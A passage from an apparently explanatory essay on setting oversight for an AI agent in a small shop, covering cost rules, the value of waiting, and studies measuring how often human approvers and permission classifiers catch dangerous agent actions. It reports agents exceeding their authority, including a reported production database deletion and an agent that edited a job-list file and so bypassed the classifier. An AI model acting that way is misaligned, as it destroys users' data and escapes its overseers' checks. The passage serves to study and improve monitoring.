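The method also learns only from losses that have already happened. Suppose the shop's agent would wrongly delete the database once in 10,000 actions. That rate is 500 times lower than a 5% target, so the long run of safe actions would keep pushing w down, and caution would be near its lowest when the deletion came up. The update afterwards would add only 0.095 to w. The loss is also capped at 1, so the worst possible event counts no more than 20 ordinary violations with a loss of 0.05 each. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly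 suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions.

CASEL's rule judges individual actions, but it has a similar gap. Because c cannot exceed 1, verification is never worthwhile under the rule when p is below 3.4%, however much the action could destroy. An action with a 1% chance of ruining the shop would run without a check. The operator could rescale c so that 1 means ruin, but with the same weights, actions that risk only ordinary mistakes would then have a c close to zero and also run without a check.

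Prohibiting unchecked action fills this gap better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule with three separate triggers. The agent pauses for a person if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The second trigger doesn't depend on p, so it still stops an agent that is confident and wrong. That would have helped PocketOS, whose agent reportedly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. To avoid pausing for every customer email, the shop could limit the second trigger to actions in R3 or R4 that affect 100 people or more. Actions 4 and 6 would then go to a person even at a p of 1%, and the cost rule would decide the rest.

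### The value of waiting

An operator can respond to an irreversible action by approving it, refusing it, or waiting, and economists have worked out when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental damage will in some important cases justify restricting an activity. In the standard example, a landowner who preserves a tract of land this year can still develop it next year, when they know more about its value, but they can't reverse the decision once they develop it. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to companies, comparing the chance to invest with a financial option that its holder can use now or keep.

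Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average, which looks like a good investment. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit, and the company should build at once.

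The same comparison applies to the shop's agent. Suppose it is about to delete 2,000 records that it has flagged as duplicates. Deleting them gains the shop $50 if they are duplicates, but there is a 0.5% chance that they aren't, and then the shop loses $5,800. Deleting now is worth 0.995 × $50 − 0.005 × $5,800 = $20.75 on average, so an agent that compares only "delete" with "don't delete" should go ahead. If a colleague who knows whether the records are duplicates will be back tomorrow, and a day's delay costs $2, waiting to ask is worth 0.995 × $50 − $2 = $47.75.

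Economists at first disagreed about what to call the gain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and business versions of option value were formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. One is the value of learning once you have kept the choice open, and the other is the net value of keeping it open when you expect to learn. In the shop's case, the colleague's answer is worth $29, and waiting for it is worth $27 because the delay costs $2. The $27 figure is the one to use when deciding whether to hold an action.

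Waiting wins in the shop's calculation even with plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on unusual caution. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) uses the theory to argue that systems that maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. That is true of a system that treats the decision as now or never, as CASEL's rule does when it compares the costs of a single step. But maximising expected value gives the right answer once waiting is added to the list of checks, with its own γ for the errors that new information would reveal and its own cost for the delay.

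Waiting has this value only if somebody will learn something in the meantime. The OECD describes the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary third element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Holding the 300 discount emails in the outbox for ten minutes does no good if nobody looks at them and no software checks the code. If a marketing employee gets a copy at the start, the delay may well be worthwhile.

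Deadlines complicate the decision because some options expire while others stay open. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the expected gain from new information is at least as large as the loss from waiting, it is best to decide now only on the options about to expire and leave the rest for later. The paper tests this on simulated stock ordering, where a cheap supplier stops taking orders before a new sales forecast arrives and a more expensive one stays open. A learning agent got better results when it left orders from the expensive supplier until after the forecast. With a surcharge on late orders above about 0.54 per unit, ordering early became the better choice in some situations.

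For action 5, the shop can hold the cancellation until it has seen the morning's sales. The software should then send the request to a person early enough to get an answer before the supplier's 5:00 p.m. deadline.

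## Testing whether the assigned oversight catches errors

An oversight level sets how much checking an action gets, such as a minute of somebody's attention before a deletion, but the operator cares about the share of errors that the check stops. The cost rule that sent the deletion of 2,000 customer records to a person was based on the assumption that human approval leaves 4% of errors in place, but it left 86% in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026.

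### The approval experiment

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, telling them they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier-based check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

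The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Even the testers' early rate was lower than that of the most tired reviewers in Turan's simulation, who catch 20% of errors.

Using both checks would have been little better than using the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, but people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. An operator can't assume that someone reading the same prompt will catch what an automated check lets through.

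The usual explanation is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Neither figure measures how often users catch errors, because most prompts are harmless and deserve approval, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another one. Still, the contrast suggests that people review a single plan more carefully than each command in a long series.

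Fatigue is one reason people approve too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may also reflect habit or pressure to deliver. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without showing what it would do to the files.

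Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious unrequested harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the harm rate in manually approved sessions however well developers read the approval prompts.

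Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't do them any harm, so someone guarding their own company's data would probably do better than 13.6%. But the gap is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it, at least for plainly dangerous commands.

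### When people catch more

Two smaller studies found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had stated. In one case, the user had allowed only summary totals to go to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

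| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Arranging those facts, the last step, may have made no difference, because the gap between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance with 20 people per screen. For action 6, a useful prompt would show that the agent is about to delete 2,000 records, that no backup exists, and that the employee named 1,990 in the instruction.

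Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven, but the rate varied widely between actions. Of these participants, 88.2% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 20.6% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

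Yan also let some participants write standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed each action individually. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-writers saw only the prompts their own rules produced, but it provides no evidence that the shop's staff will enforce rules more strictly if they write them.

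Errors made up half of the requests in one study and 39% of the actions in the other. In real work they are rare, and people miss more of what they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, this effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Judging an agent's request is a different task from spotting a shape in a picture, but a catch rate measured where errors are common probably overstates the share that reviewers would catch in an office where errors are rare.

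### When the classifier catches less

The classifier's 89% also depends on the cases used in the test. Anthropic reported that, in an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

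Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the April 2026 version on cases chosen to be hard in this way. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 scenarios in which a user asks for one of four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services or removing stored files. The scenarios vary in how specific the request is, how many things it might affect (the *blast radius*), and whether the setting is low- or high-risk. Items that the user may change sit next to similar items that belong to someone else.

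The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one item outside the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Unsafe actions | Number | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that never went to the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

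Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, but in AmPermBench some of those files held the live list of jobs or stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an object, it edited the list instead, unintentionally bypassing the classifier. The shop could have the same gap if it checks every call to its record-deletion tool but not the scripts that can write to the same database.

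The misses among checked actions have a different cause. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the results of those calls. Withholding the results protects the classifier from instructions hidden in them, but without them it often can't tell who owns the job that an agent is about to cancel.

The results by blast radius complicate setting oversight by footprint, because small, precise errors got through most often. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. The researchers warn that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference, and the confidence intervals they report for the two rates overlap, although they describe them as separate. In high-risk settings, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Specificity showed no clear pattern.

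Ji and colleagues say that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately tested the boundary of what the user had authorised. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April, but Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) still found it fairly permissive in a later independent test, reported in *Ajar*. They took 97 harmless tasks, generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need, and recorded which ones five safeguards would allow. They weighted each call 1, 3, 9 or 27, according to whether anyone could undo it and whether it reached other people or money. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while the other four allowed 8% to 13%. It allowed 54% of the calls when they were counted without weights, so much of what it allowed was minor, such as an unnecessary balance check. It also refused far fewer legitimate calls than the others.

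### Redoing the calculation for the deletion

The rule compares checks by adding the expected harm that remains to the cost of checking. For action 6, the chance of error *p* is 10% and the consequence *c* is 0.90, so *pc* is 0.09, which is the cost of running the deletion directly. Approval costs 0.05375 before any errors slip through, and an automated check costs 0.02. If approval leaves 86.4% of errors in place, its total cost is

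0.864 × 0.09 + 0.05375 = 0.132

which is worse than no check at all. A classifier that leaves 11% in place, at the same price as the automated check, costs

0.11 × 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.030

The other studies give very different answers for the same deletion.

| Check | Source of the catch rate | Errors left in place | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 0.090 |
| Approval | Original assumption | 4% | 0.057 |
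| Approval | Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 24.2% | 0.076 |
| Approval | Yan, approving each action | 40.4% | 0.090 |
| Approval | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | 0.103 |
| Approval | Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 0.132 |
| Automated | Anthropic's experiment | 11% | 0.030 |
| Automated | Original assumption | 42% | 0.058 |
| Automated | AmPermBench | 81% | 0.093 |

The automated check is either by far the best option or slightly worse than no oversight, depending on which study the shop believes. Approval is worthwhile only if the approver catches at least 60% of errors.

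None of these rates applies directly to the shop. Anthropic's testers were reading shell commands, which are much harder to understand than "delete 2,000 customer records". But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the shop's most likely mistake is a list of duplicates that includes ten genuine customers. A request to delete that list looks exactly like a correct one, so neither an employee nor a classifier could tell it was wrong without checking the records. Auto mode is also designed for programming, and a check on refunds and mailing lists would need different rules and information. The shop therefore needs to measure its own rates, at least for the few kinds of action that could do it serious harm.

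### Auditing by footprint

The first way to get those figures is to review actions that have already gone through. If the shop reviews a random 1% of a month's 30,000 calls, only two or three of those 300 are likely to be irreversible (at Anthropic's rate of 0.8%). With the same effort, it could review all 240 irreversible calls and 60 of the others.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the problem using work that is 95% routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. A random sample of 100 items contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss changes it by 2.5 points.

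A sample weighted towards actions with large footprints overstates how common they are, so the shop must correct for this when estimating an overall error rate. Each of the 60 ordinary calls represents 496 others like it, while each irreversible call represents only itself. If one of the 60 is wrong, the shop should expect roughly 500 errors among that month's ordinary calls, though one case is very weak evidence.

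To calculate a catch rate, the shop also needs to count the errors the check stopped. Suppose approvers correctly rejected nine requests in a month, and the audit finds six wrong actions they approved. They caught 9 of 15 errors, or 60%. The real rate will be lower if the auditor misses the same errors as the approvers, so the auditor should have evidence the approvers lacked, such as later complaints and a comparison of the database before and after. That comparison would also reveal changes that never went through the check, like the file edits in AmPermBench.

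### Planting test cases

Serious errors may be too rare for an audit to find enough of them. The shop can plant some, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, by putting a wrong request in the approval queue and making sure that nothing happens if somebody approves it. The cases should resemble mistakes the agent might really make:

- a discount of $100 where the instruction said $10
- a cancellation of the wrong supplier's order
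- a deletion list with ten extra customers

Each planted error should have a correct counterpart, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some test cases should arrive late in the day, because Anthropic's results suggest that people catch the fewest errors then. Test cases should also be rare. If a quarter of all requests were planted errors, employees would start looking for them, and the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate on ordinary days. In fairness, employees should know that test cases exist, but not when they will appear.

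Planting cases improves people's attention less than one might hope. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers caught no more cancers when test images were inserted than when two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. The shop should use planted cases mainly for measurement.

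An automated check is easier to test because it doesn't tire, and the shop can run hundreds of cases in an afternoon. Whoever adjusts the check shouldn't see all the cases. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic used one set to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on a second set that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

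### How many cases are enough

If a check misses a share *m* of errors, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So if a check catches all *n*, the shop can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends this rule for samples of more than 30.

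| Planted cases, none missed | Miss rate is at most about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 75 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

The shop would therefore need 75 cases without a miss to support the original assumption that approvers leave 4% of errors in place. At two planted cases a week, that would take about nine months. If the approvers miss one of the 75, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 6.3%. The shop needs far fewer cases to show that approval of the deletion is worth having at all. That only requires the approvers to miss less than 40% of errors, and by the exact formula, six catches out of six are enough.

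The cases have to differ meaningfully from one another. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from their 97 tasks but calculated their margins of error from the 97, because one misjudgement about a task can affect every test based on it. Similarly, 300 versions of the same wrong mailing list are closer to one case than to 300. Automated checks that use a language model can also give different answers to the same question. When the researchers repeated identical questions, 4–5% of auto mode's verdicts differed between runs, so the shop should run its most serious cases several times.

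The bound applies only to the kinds of error the shop planted, so a perfect record on wrong discounts does not show whether the oversight would catch leaked addresses.

### Changing the thresholds

Once the shop has measured the catch rate, it can use that rate in the cost rule instead of the assumed one. A check is better than running an action directly when *pc* is greater than the cost of the check divided by the share of errors it catches.

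| Check | Share of errors caught | Worth using when *pc* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 19% | 0.105 |
| Automated | 58% | 0.034 |
| Automated | 89% | 0.022 |
| Approval | 13.6% | 0.395 |
| Approval | 60% | 0.090 |
| Approval | 96% | 0.056 |

If the automated check catches 89% of errors, it is the cheapest option for the discount email, the cancelled order and the deletion. If it catches only 19%, the rule would let all six of the shop's actions run unchecked.

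Under the rule, the shop therefore uses a check less when it works poorly. That is reasonable for refunds, since a check that doesn't work isn't worth running, but it would be reckless for the deletion. When a check on a serious action fails its test, the shop should improve the check or restrict the action. It could show approvers the consequence and the original instruction, send them fewer routine requests, or make a backup before every mass deletion. If none of this works, it can remove the agent's permission to delete records.

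The separate rule that a person must review hard-to-undo actions affecting 100 or more people can stay, but the employee reviewing them has to do more than click on a prompt. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its experiment, because carefully checking one deletion a week differs from answering the sixtieth prompt of a session. Reviewers can also help when an automated monitor lacks the evidence to judge an action. Hossain and colleagues' monitor reports "unknown" in those cases, and they propose sending each one to a person with a note of what is missing.

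The shop should also give serious misses more weight. Suppose it plants 16 wrong shipping notes (*c* = 0.05) and four wrong deletions (*c* = 0.90). A check that misses two of the 20 errors has a miss rate of 10%, whichever two it misses. Weighted by *c*, the miss rate is about 2% if both were notes and 41% if both were deletions.

One missed deletion is reason enough to tighten the check immediately, but the shop should loosen it only when the upper bound on the miss rate, not just the best estimate, is low enough. After a change to the model, the tools or the approval screen, the shop should restart its count of clean cases.
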